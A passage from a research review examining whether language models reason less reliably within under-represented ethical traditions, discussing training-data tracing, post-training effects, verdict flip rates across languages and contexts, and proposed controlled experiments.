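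Other methods, such as influence functions, estimate directly how much a training example affected an answer. They use the model's gradients (the adjustments that each training example would make to it). Liu and colleagues consider influence functions too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens. *TRAK* (2023) presents a method of this general kind that needs less computation, and describes a way to check such estimates. Researchers train a finished model further on a known set of texts and record which questions it answers correctly only afterwards, so they know that those answers came from the texts. For a similar test of ethics, researchers could train a model on commentaries on the *Analects* and record which of its judgements changed.

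### Tracing 26,000 moral answers

*One Model, Many Morals* is the largest application of OLMoTrace to ethics. It traced 26,382 English answers from OLMo-2-32B, along with 6,072 Chinese answers to CMoralEval and 970 answers to UniMoral in the five other languages. About 3.1 per cent of the English text matched the retrieved training documents word for word. The paper concludes that the model abstracts from its training data instead of reproducing it.

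The low figure supports this less strongly than it seems to. The first step of OLMoTrace finds matches for nearly all of an answer, so the overlap depends mostly on how many matches the filter keeps. The researchers report using a "span-density cap of 0.05" and also call the overlap "span density". If the two are the same quantity, the overlap could never have exceeded 5 per cent, even for a model that copied everything. It would be more informative to report how long the matches were and compare them with matches for human-written answers to the same questions.

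The researchers' other evidence against copying is better. Overlap was about 3.1 per cent in both correct and incorrect answers, so copying does not seem to help the model get the expected verdict. Of the matched text, 86 per cent was in the model's working, 12 per cent in its explanation and about 1 per cent in its decision. But the decision is presumably much shorter than the working, so it has little text to match.

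More than 90 per cent of the documents retrieved for the English answers came from DCLM, a filtered web crawl that makes up a large part of OLMo-2's training data. DCLM is so large that it would supply most of the matches even if the model had learned its ethics from other data. It supplied a smaller share, between 67 and 75 per cent, of the top-ranked documents for each group of benchmarks.

Post-training data supplied roughly 80 times as many of the documents for English answers as its size would predict. It supplied only 2.8 per cent of them, compared with 96.4 per cent from pretraining, but it contains just 1.6 billion of the 4.6 trillion tokens, or about 0.03 per cent. One reason may be format, since post-training data is full of step-by-step explanations and the prompts asked for exactly that. The researchers make this point about the non-English answers, where the later stages supplied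 more of the matches, and it applies to English too.

The table shows DCLM's share of the retrieved documents and some of the pages that matched most often.

| Language of answers | From DCLM (%) | Pages matched most often |
|---|---|---|
| English | Over 90 | A textbook chapter on ethical decisions in management, a debate on utilitarianism, a pastor's blog |
| Chinese | About 51 | Essay services for students, a university journal, articles on video games |
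| Arabic | 72–78 | Blogs on Middle Eastern politics, mostly in English |
| Hindi | 72–78 | Careers advice, education blogs, Indian political commentary |
| Spanish | 72–78 | A law blog, Jesuit reflections on scripture, news pages |
| Russian | 18 | Legal information, Latvian political news, wikiHow guides |

The counts for individual pages are misleading. The management chapter appears 10,923 times in the results for English, probably because it contains a stock phrase that the model often uses. Some texts are also counted twice. A post on the pastor's blog and the monthly archive containing it each have 8,159 matches, and two copies of an essay on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann each have 7,280.

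The debate on utilitarianism may have 10,278 matches partly because of the prompts. When the researchers searched the matched phrases for names of ethical theories and philosophers, they found them often in answers to the parts of ETHICS about utilitarianism, deontology and virtue, where the prompts name the theory, and almost never in answers to the common-sense part. The search terms they list include care ethics, but nothing Confucian or African.

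Most retrieved pages were in the same language as the answer (97 per cent for English and 89 per cent for Chinese, counting only documents with a web address). Because it also found much the same ethical frameworks across languages, *One Model, Many Morals* concludes that models can reach similar moral reasoning from different training text. However, the two findings come from different models. The paper traced OLMo-2 but identified frameworks only in the explanations of Qwen-3.5-27B. Supporting the conclusion would require labelling OLMo's explanations as well. A word-for-word search will also nearly always find pages in the language of the answer, so a Chinese answer based on an idea from an English philosophy page would still match Chinese text.

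### Do common cultures leave more behind?

The food and clothing study by Li and colleagues is the best analogue for the frequency hypothesis, that models reason less well within traditions that are scarce in their training data. The study dates from December 2024 and uses a model that is small by today's standards. But it measures both how often something appears in the corpus and what a model trained on that corpus does with it, and it covers enough cultures to look for a relationship between the two.

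The researchers collected 300 completions per culture on each topic and extracted the dishes and garments. To decide which ones the model had memorised as belonging to a culture, they took the documents that mentioned each dish and calculated what share clearly linked it to each culture for which the model had produced it. If one culture's share stood out from the rest by at least 2.6 standard deviations, they counted the dish as memorised for that culture. Biryani met this threshold for India, but roast turkey did not meet it for any culture. People born in eight of the cultures judged whether the items were typical of their own culture, and their answers broadly agreed with the method, more closely for clothing than for food.

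Across cultures, the rank correlation between the number of documents and the number of memorised items was 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing, where 1 means the two orderings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The model had memorised at least one dish for 97 of the 110 cultures, but at least one garment for only 45.

Part of this correlation may come from the method. A culture mentioned frequently in the corpus has more chances to appear in the same document as any given dish. If Ghanaians and Togolese eat the same stew and the web has more pages about Ghana, the stew is more likely to count as memorised for Ghana. Frequently mentioned cultures also tend to have other advantages that could help a model, such as many recipes in English.

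The answers the model gave when it had memorised nothing are just as relevant to ethics. Generic items such as chicken and rice, which it produced for at least half of the cultures, made up 79 per cent of the food responses. Memorised dishes made up only 4 per cent on average, although the figure for Mexico was 42 per cent. The model also attributed items from better-known cultures to others, for example by describing South Koreans as wearing kimonos. The more documents there were about a culture, the more often its dishes and clothes appeared in answers about other cultures, with correlations of 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing.

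Ethical reasoning could fail in similar ways. If a model's training data contained little about ubuntu, the model might give advice that suits any tradition, such as to communicate openly and respect everyone's feelings. Or it might borrow from a better-known tradition and defend the sheep's owner by appealing to Kantian dignity. To test for both failures, a researcher could ask for judgements within several traditions, remove the traditions' names from the answers, and see whether specialists could tell which tradition each answer was meant to represent.

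Still, applying an ethic requires much more than linking miso soup with Japan. Advising the son as a Confucian would involves recognising that the thief is his father, recalling what a son owes a father who does wrong, working out how to remonstrate without humiliating him, and deciding what to do if he refuses to listen. A model could use many Confucian terms correctly and fail at the last two steps. It might also do well with few Confucian texts in its training data, because novels and advice columns from around the world show people trying to correct a parent without losing the parent's trust. The relationship with frequency could therefore be weaker for ethics than for food, or it could depend on the number of worked cases instead of mentions.

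### Moral distinctions before and after post-training

The evidence that pretraining matters for morality in particular comes mainly from Yu and colleagues, who found that models can tell moral foundations apart before any post-training. They measured the gap, in standard deviations, between the scores of Reddit posts relevant to a foundation and those of other posts. Across seven models and five foundations, the gaps ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. Authority had the highest median, at 0.39, and Loyalty the lowest, at 0.24. These results give no sign that models trained on web text learn about harm but fail to recognise talk of hierarchy and obedience, which matter in Confucian ethics.

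These distinctions also affect what the models do. Yu and colleagues added the direction for one moral foundation to a model's activations while the model answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the model's score on that foundation rose or fell roughly in proportion to how much of the direction they added.

The sharpening of Care after post-training was large in Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.35, and the blurring in Qwen2.5-7B ranged from 0.09 to 0.34. The distance for Sanctity rose by 0.25 in Mistral-7B, while Llama-3.1-70B hardly changed. The measurements are somewhat biased towards finding a fall, because Yu and colleagues compared each pair of models at the layer where the untuned one separated the posts best. If post-training had moved a distinction to another layer, the distinction would appear to have weakened. But the questionnaire test supports the result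 for Qwen, where the same push had between a quarter and half as much effect after post-training as before. In Llama-3.1-8B, the push had more than three times as much effect after post-training.

These results don't establish which training stage determines how a model applies moral concepts. A model that clearly distinguishes Authority from Care may still have learned in post-training to prioritize one of them.

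### Post-training as a rival explanation

The rival to the frequency hypothesis is that models favour certain kinds of moral reasoning because their developers trained them to. Developers want models that refuse dangerous requests and treat users kindly, so they write principles and choose example answers that emphasise avoiding harm and showing concern. If that training is strong enough, a model might give a gentle, harm-averse answer to almost any moral question, and the amount of Mencius in its corpus would matter little.

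The first stage of post-training can change a model's opinions quickly. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained four Llama and Qwen models on example conversations and tested them along the way with 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. One dataset, WildChat, contains real users' conversations with an older OpenAI model that tended to stay neutral. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same starting model on another dataset, Alpaca, barely changed its neutrality and raised its support for immigration by 15 points.

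The next stage, in which models learn from preferences between pairs of answers, usually had less effect, though one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets tend to express the same values, so the model has little to learn from the contrast. When they built a dataset whose paired answers differed in values, preference training could shift the models considerably. Samway and colleagues similarly found that preference data alone changed how consequentialist a model's explanations were.

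*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the Knobe effect, people's tendency to rate a harmful side effect as more intentional than a helpful one. Across 80 scenarios, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models showed the effect more strongly after fine-tuning than before. However, models with only pretraining often answer rating questions erratically, which could hide an effect that was already there.

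*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) summarises earlier work on OLMo-3, which found evidence that the model's decision to refuse a request depended on a single internal direction related to harm. Its moral judgements drew on about two-thirds of a much broader set of moral directions. Studying the model's refusals would therefore give a narrower picture of its ethics than studying its judgements.

The language of care is easy to find in what AI developers publish. *AI companies are adopting ‘care language’*, a July 2026 blog post by Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney, cites the constitution that Anthropic published in January for its model Claude. According to the post, Anthropic asks in it for genuine care and for attention to users' well-being, autonomy and dignity. The post also cites a June policy paper from OpenAI, but that paper recommends care work for people who lose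 their jobs, which has no obvious bearing on how a model reasons.

The post warns of "care-washing", which means using the language of care to make a product seem ethical while the company pursues its own interests. It argues that care is a relationship, and that discouraging someone from using a chatbot is often more caring than keeping the conversation going. Noddings would agree that kind words are not enough. A model trained to sound caring may never get feedback on whether its help worked. But a second model that labels its answers could still classify them as care ethics, and some of the care ethics in Qwen's explanations may come from such training. Developers' principles also include some, such as autonomy and dignity, that are closer to Kant than to care ethics.

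### Experiments that would separate the two

If the frequency explanation is right, adding Confucian text to the training corpus should improve a model's Confucian reasoning and leave its ubuntu reasoning largely unchanged. If the post-training explanation is right, the model should use more language of care and harm after post-training, whichever tradition the prompt names, even Kant's.

The simplest approach is to compare the same model before and after post-training, as Yu and colleagues did. Because the pretraining is identical, any difference must come from post-training or from how the model is prompted. Prompting is a real problem because post-trained models take messages in a chat format that models fresh from pretraining have never learned. *Principled Under Pressure* found that the plain format needed for models without post-training introduced effects of its own with two of Ai2's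 post-training recipes, but not with Meta's. Testing several formats, and checkpoints saved at each stage of training, would help to reveal such effects.

Bhatia and colleagues gave one pretrained model several kinds of post-training. This shows how much post-training can change the model's behaviour, but not how much the pretraining corpus contributes, which they leave to future work.

To measure the corpus's contribution, researchers need the reverse design, which applies one post-training recipe to models that differ only in their pretraining. For example, they could train one model on an ordinary corpus and another on the same corpus with ten times as much Confucian text, then give both the same post-training and the same cases, and have specialists score the reasoning. A third model should get an equal amount of extra text on a subject such as Chinese legal history, to check that any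 improvement comes from the ethics and not just from more material about China. Repeating the experiment with a second post-training recipe that avoids the vocabulary of care would show whether pretraining and post-training interact, since rich Confucian pretraining might help only if post-training does not hide its effect.

Training several models from scratch is expensive. It would be cheaper to continue training a pretrained model on the additional text and then apply the shared recipe. This would be less realistic, because text that comes last in training may have more influence than text spread through the whole corpus.

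*Principled Under Pressure* describes a planned experiment that will apply one post-training recipe to several pretrained models, to find out why models' actions differ from their judgements. In OLMo-3, this gap existed before post-training and barely changed in the later stages, but that was not true of every model family. The experiment does not concern ethical traditions, but once the models exist, it would take little extra work to ask them a few hundred questions about whether to report a father or a neighbour who has stolen a sheep.

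## Whether judgements are less stable in under-represented traditions

No study appears to have measured both an ethical tradition's share of the training text and the stability of a model's judgements within that tradition. The evidence on stability comes from studies of how often models contradict themselves, nearly all of which use Western theories. Their results depend heavily on what the researchers change between questions.

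### Four kinds of change

A tester can ask a model whether a son should report his father for stealing a sheep. She can then ask again using the same prompt, reword it, translate it into Chinese, or replace the father with a stranger.

A repeated prompt can get a new answer because models usually generate each word partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called the temperature. This randomness also affects the other comparisons. If 80 per cent of a model's answers are that the son should stay silent, two runs of the same prompt will disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 per cent. So if the tester rewords the prompt, runs each version once and finds that 32 per cent of the verdicts flip, the rewording may have had no effect. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness but can hide how fragile a verdict is. If the probabilities favour silence by 51 to 49, the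 model will give the same answer every time the prompt is repeated, but a trivial rewording could reverse it.

A mere rewording is not morally relevant in any tradition. Translation is less clear-cut, because a model might infer from a question in Chinese that the user has different moral expectations. Replacing the father with a stranger should often change a Confucian's verdict but not a utilitarian's. It may also change a care ethicist's verdict, since the son has no caring relation with the stranger.

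The next table gives invented flip rates for a model that judges 100 versions of the sheep case, first as a utilitarian and then as a Confucian.

| What changes | Utilitarian flips (%) | Confucian flips (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt again) | 4 | 4 |
| Wording | 6 | 6 |
| Language | 10 | 10 |
| Father becomes stranger | 5 | 90 |
| Average | 6.25 | 27.5 |

On average, the model is more than four times as unstable when it reasons as a Confucian. But the whole difference comes from the row in which the thief becomes a stranger, a change a Confucian ought to respond to. If a Confucian verdict should always change in that row, the model's mistakes there are the 10 per cent of cases in which its verdict stayed the same. Counting those instead brings the Confucian average down to 7.5. A test that penalises all variation would also give a better score to a model that ignored the relationship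 altogether.

### Contradictions under three Western theories

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested three small open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on four scenarios. In one, you tell your dying mother, who has dementia, that her dead husband is at the grocery store. The others concern a library budget, a choice between palliative care for children and a screening clinic that would save more lives, and the dismissal of a remorseful employee. Each prompt ended with a remark that reflected deontology, utilitarianism or virtue ethics without naming the theory, followed by the question "Is this morally correct?" Each theory's remark had three versions, which made 36 prompts and, across the three models, 108 answers.

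To find contradictions, Gemini-based software and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, a formal language with symbols for what is necessary or possible and, in one branch, for what is obligatory or permissible. Two formulas conflict if, for example, one answer requires the library to share its money evenly and another permits it to favour the busiest branches. Nokhiz and colleagues compared the three answers to each scenario in pairs and reported the share of pairs that conflicted.

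Three answers make three pairs, so the score for one model and scenario can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If the answers were a plain yes or no, a single differing answer would conflict with both of the others and raise the score from 0 to 2/3. A score of 1 would be impossible, because at least two of the three answers would agree. But Llama scored 1 on the deontological version of the dementia case, so some of its conflicts there must be something other than a reversed verdict.

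The table below converts the published fractions back into numbers of conflicting pairs. Each scenario cell covers nine pairs, three per model.

| Scenario | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a mother with dementia | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Library budget | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Palliative care or screening | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Remorseful employee | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total out of 36 | 9 | 7 | 3 |

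The paper's headline figure, contradictions in up to 78 per cent of pairs, comes from the top left cell, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. Overall, 9 of 36 pairs conflicted under deontology (25 per cent), 7 under utilitarianism (19 per cent) and 3 under virtue ethics (8 per cent). The paper prints averages of 22 and 14 per cent for the last two, which don't match its own scores by scenario. Even if the pairs were independent, which they aren't, a gap as large as the one between deontology and virtue ethics would arise by chance about 11 per cent of the time.

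The worked example for the dementia case also suggests that the scoring is too strict. According to one of Llama's answers, whether the lie was right depended on motivations and consequences. According to another, it depended on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother. The researchers translated both as "if and only if" statements, inferred that the two conditions had to be equivalent, and treated the answers as inconsistent because the conditions differ in meaning. But two answers can name different factors without contradicting each other, just as a picnic can depend on both the weather and whether someone's sister can come.

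The prompts also differed in more than wording. One includes the criticism that the person who lies violates a universal duty to tell the truth. Another includes the criticism that the person who tells the truth puts a rigid rule above the duty to protect someone vulnerable. "This" in the final question therefore refers to lying in one prompt and to honesty in the other. The test partly measures how far a model's answer follows the argument in the prompt. In addition, a care ethicist could appeal to protecting someone vulnerable as easily as a Kantian could.

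The 78 per cent figure is therefore hard to interpret, but the results do not support the idea that scarcity is the main cause of instability. Deontology had the most conflicts even though it is one of the best documented theories in English. The dementia case produced seven conflicts with deontological remarks and none with remarks about virtue, which suggests that how difficult a case is depends on the theory applied to it.

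Earlier tests based on Moral Foundations Theory also found instability in common kinds of moral concern. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) placed random dialogue from books before a moral questionnaire. GPT-3's scores for fairness and loyalty to one's group hardly changed, while its scores for authority and harm varied more, even though harm is a common topic in web text. In *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025), Llama-3-70B often chose the action that fitted Authority when it had six options, but disagreed with that action when asked about it on its own. This inconsistency could matter for Confucian ethics, though respect for authority is only part of that tradition.

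### Conflict between two well-known theories

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for a source of unstable answers in the internal activity of six models. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Xu and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of the five parts of the ETHICS benchmark. The deontology probe, for example, learned to predict the correct labels for the deontology items. If such a simple classifier predicts the labels well, the information it needs must already be in the model's activity in an accessible form.

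In Llama-3.3-70B, the virtue probe was 95 per cent accurate and the utilitarianism probe 84 per cent. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model encodes character traits more readily than evaluations of outcomes. However, the virtue items ask whether a trait fits a character, while the utilitarian items ask which of two situations is better, so the gap may come from the difference between the tasks. The gap is also the reverse of the one in MoReBench, where models' reasoning was better under Bentham's utilitarianism than under Aristotle's virtue ethics.

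The deontology probe got 67 per cent of the virtue items right, but the common-sense probe got only 51 per cent of the justice items right, about the same as guessing. The probes were therefore not simply detecting whether something was good or bad. They assigned high confidence even to their wrong predictions.

To connect these patterns with unstable answers, Xu and colleagues gave each scenario a conflict score:

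C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

Here p_d and p_u are the probabilities from the deontology and utilitarianism probes. Each c is the confidence of the corresponding prediction, 2|p − 0.5|, which is 0 when the probability is 0.5 and 1 when it is 0 or 1. C is high only when the two predictions are confident and opposite. Suppose the probabilities that the son's silence is acceptable are 0.1 for deontology and 0.9 for utilitarianism. The difference is 0.8, both confidences are 0.8, and C is 0.64. If the utilitarian probability is 0.55 instead, the difference is still 0.45, but the lower confidence is only 0.1, so C falls to 0.045.

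The researchers took scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of the conflict scores and had the models answer each one ten times at a high temperature of 1.2. They measured variation by entropy, which is zero when all ten answers agree and highest when they split five to five. Conflict and entropy correlated at 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B, so conflict accounted for roughly a tenth of the variance in entropy. Leaving out the middle half of the scenarios probably made these correlations higher than they would be across the full range.

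Xu and colleagues acknowledge that difficult scenarios could cause both the conflict and the varied answers. Their further checks also cast doubt on the probes. When they reworded scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions often changed, so the probes partly depend on the benchmark's wording. Pushing a model's activity in the direction found by a probe affected whether the model preferred option A or B, but did not make its ethical judgements more accurate.

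If the correlation holds up under better controls, it would suggest a cause of instability other than scarcity. A model that has learned a lot about both deontology and utilitarianism may have strong, opposed tendencies in the same case. Adding Confucian text to its training data might make its verdict on the sheep less stable when the prompt names no tradition, because that would add another competing tendency.

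### Input language and reasoning language

Most comparisons between languages change both the language a model reads and the language it reasons in. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) separated the two in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* by adding conditions in which the model read a story in English and reasoned about it in Chinese, or the reverse. They tested 13 models, nine of them in all four conditions. The stories were 847 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from the Chinese benchmark CMoralEval.

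In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents when it reasoned in English and supported them when it reasoned in Chinese, whichever language the story was in.

Changing the reasoning language altered the share of verdicts against the narrator by about 7 percentage points on average, roughly twice the effect of changing the story's language (about 3.4 points). Counts of individual verdict flips give a different result. On the Reddit stories, changing the reasoning language produced 0.82 to 1.15 flips for every flip from changing the story's language, depending on the model. On the Chinese stories, the ratio ranged from 0.56 to 1.08, so the story's language often mattered more.

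The share of verdicts that flip can differ from the shift in the average verdict because opposite flips cancel out in an average. Suppose changing the reasoning language and changing the story's language each flip 150 verdicts out of 1,000. If the first change makes 110 verdicts more lenient and 40 harsher, the average moves by 7 points. If the second makes 92 more lenient and 58 harsher, the average moves by 3.4 points. With either change, a user who asks the same question in two languages has a 15% chance of getting a different answer.

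The models' highest flip rates across the two collections ranged from 16 per cent for GLM-4.6 to 37 per cent for Ernie-4.5-21B. Both are Chinese models and were presumably trained on plenty of Chinese text, so the amount of Chinese text can't be the only thing that affects the flip rate.

These flips don't show that Confucian judgements are unstable, because the prompts did not ask for Confucian reasoning. In another story, a woman wonders whether to tell a family secret to her husband's adult child, who was born before their marriage. Models treated disclosure as a violation of privacy when they reasoned in English and as a family responsibility when they reasoned in Chinese. A model that always applied one set of values in English and another in Chinese would fail a test of consistency between languages, even though its judgements were stable within each. Naming the tradition in both languages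 would help testers distinguish such a model from an unstable one. Li and colleagues found that the relative influence of the moral foundations stayed much the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, while the overall harshness of the verdicts shifted.

Some of the shift could have simpler explanations. The models wrote less when they reasoned in Chinese, and shorter reasoning went with more lenient verdicts. The instructions also told models to think as a native Chinese speaker, which may have led them to role-play. Some models often kept reasoning in Chinese when told to use English. People show a similar effect. In an experiment by Albert Costa and others, cited by Li and colleagues, bilinguals made more utilitarian choices in a foreign language.

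The analysis also revealed a problem that affects any test of Confucian ethics. Results for the Authority foundation differed unexpectedly between the two collections, because the Reddit stories mostly concern families and the Chinese ones institutions. Li and colleagues therefore divided Authority into filial piety (*xiao*) and loyalty to institutions (*zhong*), which improved their predictions. In the sheep case, filial piety favours silence and loyalty to the state favours testimony, so a model could switch from one to the other, reverse its verdict, and still get the same score for Authority.

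### When a stranger becomes a relative

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, deliberately varied relationships. They started from 302 dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule and wrote versions that spelled out the good consequences, described someone's suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the person deciding. In one dilemma, killing a gang's leader is the only way to save some hostages, who become "your family" in the relational version. Each of 22 models answered every version 60 times, with three forms of the question and both orders of the options, so that the effects of chance and layout would largely average out.

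Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, consequences had the largest effect and relationships the smallest. In the 34 relational dilemmas about breaking the law, which most resemble the sheep case, the relationship added only 4.5 points. This broadly matches *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, where a closer relationship barely affected whether models thought it right to report an offence.

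In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, by contrast, relationships had the largest effect, at 12.2 points, followed by suffering at 10.5 and consequences at 8.3. Since 86 per cent of the participants had a European cultural background, concern for relationships is evidently not confined to societies with a Confucian or ubuntu tradition. A Confucian or a care ethicist might complain that the models' verdicts change too little, but Sauter and Schirmer leave open how much they should change.

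The study compares the flip rate with "boundary mass", the share of dilemmas in which the original probability of breaking the rule was close to one half, for example between 0.4 and 0.6. This helps to separate a considered change from a fragile verdict, because a model with a lot of boundary mass will flip easily for any reason. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 had little boundary mass but often flipped after details about consequences or suffering were added, so those details probably mattered to the verdicts. However, the study did not include morally irrelevant additions for comparison, such as the colour of the gang leader's coat.

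Sauter and Schirmer also raised and lowered this sensitivity in Llama-3.1-8B by adjusting its internal activity, which reduced its scores on general benchmarks by 1 to 3 points. A developer could improve a model's score on a test that counts every changed verdict as an error by suppressing its sensitivity to relationships, but this would make the model worse at Confucian and care ethics.

### Steadier verdicts can be worse ones

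De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, made a model more consistent without improving its moral judgement. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels, used a logic program to check that each involved two incompatible duties, and trained a small Gemma model to argue about them. The model argued every dilemma from five standpoints, including care ethics. Each time, it wrote eight arguments and compared them in pairs, and the training reinforced the ones it preferred.

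Reversing the order of two options changed the model's verdict in 14.3 per cent of ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6 per cent afterwards. But its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent, and the rate at which it accepted the assumptions in users' requests for advice rose from 5.2 to 7.5 per cent. It sided with the narrator of a dispute, whichever side was narrating, about as often as before. When the model before training was given four worked examples in its prompt, reversing the options changed its verdict in only 2.1 per cent of dilemmas, but it accepted users' assumptions in 29 per cent of cases.

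The gain in consistency didn't extend to a closely related task. When the trained model had to choose the better of two arguments written by people, reversing their order changed its choice in 38.5 per cent of pairs, up from 29.9 per cent before training. So a low flip rate on one kind of question is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

Training also made the arguments for the different theories more alike in style. The model used "must" and "should" much more, and 86 per cent of the tracked stylistic features moved in the same direction for all five standpoints. This prescriptive style suits Kantian ethics better than care ethics, in which general principles play a small part. The experiment provides little other evidence about under-represented traditions, since it covers one model, trained once in each configuration, and all five standpoints are Western.

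### Other reasons for a high flip rate

If a study found that verdicts flip twice as often under ubuntu as under utilitarianism, the result would fit the scarcity explanation, as does the link between frequency and memorised dishes in the food study. But several other differences between the traditions could produce the same result.

Judgements may be less stable in some traditions because their definitions are vaguer. A prompt to maximise total well-being specifies what to compare, whereas the ubuntu maxim that a person is a person through other persons leaves much more to interpretation. If the definition permits either answer, a model that changes its verdict is not making a mistake. Researchers could check this by giving specialists in each tradition the same pairs of prompts a few weeks apart. If the specialists also changed their verdicts more often under ubuntu, the cause would probably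 be the definition or the case.

Cases can also be harder for one tradition than for another. The lie to the dying mother is a notorious kind of problem for Kantians, but a care ethicist would probably comfort her without much hesitation. The library budget might be harder for the care ethicist than for the Kantian, because she has to choose between groups of people she has never met. Care ethics could therefore look stable in a test made up mostly of family stories and erratic in one about public spending.

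Weak language skills could also make a model's judgements less stable in under-represented traditions if the tester uses Zulu for ubuntu and English for utilitarianism. *Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance* (2025) summarises an experiment by Utkarsh Agarwal and others that tested deontology, virtue ethics and consequentialism in six languages, including Hindi and Swahili. GPT-4 was the most consistent, while other models showed significant biases outside English. All three theories are common in English-language philosophy, so the language seems to have caused the problem. Testers should ask some factual questions about each story to check whether the model has understood it.

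*Western, Religious or Spiritual*, from 2023, is the closest existing study to a comparison between traditions. It tested whether justifications from Western, Abrahamic and spiritual perspectives changed models' verdicts on actions about which the three perspectives had no reason to disagree. GPT-4 was almost entirely consistent. Western justifications affected the verdicts of Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, and religious ones could make a model less willing to call an immoral action immoral. The paper suggests that the spiritual perspective may be rarer in alignment data, but this is a guess that is not based on a count.

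Sauter and Schirmer list pretraining corpus size among the factors associated with sensitivity to context. They describe this only as a correlation, and a corpus can double in size without changing any tradition's share of it.

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five families of models labelled their own answers with an ethical framework, and the study also measured how often paraphrasing changed a verdict. Comparing that rate across labels would be an easier way to get a rough estimate of stability by tradition. But the utilitarian and deontological labels account for at least 75 per cent of the answers, which leaves few for care ethics. Models presumably also choose the care label for particular kinds of cases, so a difference in stability could again reflect harder cases rather than the tradition itself.

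### What a decisive test would need

Six traditions are too few for a good test of whether the ranking by corpus share matches the ranking by stability. For six items, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − Σd²/35, where d is the difference between a tradition's two ranks and Σ means the sum over all six. To be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, the correlation must be at least 0.886 or at most −0.886. Of the 720 possible orders, 12 give 0.886 or higher and another 12 give −0.886 or lower, which together make up 3.3 per cent. The next value down, 0.829, doesn't qualify, because 42 orders (5.8 per cent) are at least that extreme.

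The rankings would have to match almost perfectly to pass the test. If utilitarianism had the most text but came third for stability, and the other five traditions were in the predicted order, the correlation would be 0.829, which is too low to pass.

Researchers could get more observations by dividing the traditions more finely, separating Mencius from Xunzi, act from rule utilitarianism, Kant from Ross, and Noddings from Held. If the true correlation were 0.5, about 30 such sub-traditions would give an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. The number needed would be higher in practice, because sub-traditions such as those of Mencius and Xunzi share many sources and aren't fully independent. Even a strong correlation would leave the cause uncertain, because better-known traditions also tend to have clearer definitions.

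Controlled training would deal with that problem. Researchers could extend the earlier design for Confucian text by giving other copies of the same model extra text on ubuntu or care ethics, then asking every copy the same questions under every tradition. If scarcity causes instability, each copy's judgements should stabilise most in the tradition it received extra text on. Vague definitions and hard cases couldn't easily explain this pattern, because they are the same for every copy. Varying the amount of extra text would show whether the benefit levels off.

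The scoring has to allow for changes that matter morally. Before the test, specialists in each tradition would mark which changes to a case should alter the verdict, and set aside the cases on which they disagree. The researchers would run every prompt perhaps 20 times to measure random variation. They would count verdicts that changed when they should not have separately from verdicts that failed to change when they should have. The specialists would also need to read a sample of the reasoning, in case the extra training had only made the model less likely to change its verdict, whatever the change to the case.

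Small studies won't be enough, because a researcher comparing two copies on separate sets of cases would need nearly 700 pairs of prompts for each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the flip rate from 15 to 10 per cent. That is about 19 times as many as Nokhiz and colleagues had for each theory. A specialist spending five minutes on each pair would need almost 60 hours to mark up one set.

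## Comparisons with human moral surveys across cultures

A model can give consistent verdicts and still be wrong about what people in Nigeria or Indonesia value. Researchers check this by comparing models' answers with surveys in which thousands of people rated moral statements or judged whether acts such as divorce and bribery can be justified. These surveys cover far more of the world than the experiments on named traditions do, but their results are given by country, and linking a country's average to an ethical tradition takes several further steps.

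The comparisons also differ in what the model has to do. Some researchers ask it to predict how the average Moroccan would answer, which tests how accurately it can describe Moroccans' views. Others ask it the survey question in Arabic and record its own answer. A model that predicts Moroccans' views accurately could still give a Moroccan user the same advice it would give a Canadian.

### Predicting the average person in 48 countries

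The largest test of prediction is *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, by Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari. Zewail's university, UMass Amherst (2026), announced its publication in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March. The human data came from 90,802 people in 48 countries (an earlier preprint had 93,198). They rated statements from 1 to 5 in an online moral foundations questionnaire covering Care, Equality, Proportionality, Loyalty, Authority and Purity (another name for Sanctity). The researchers reweighted the answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes.

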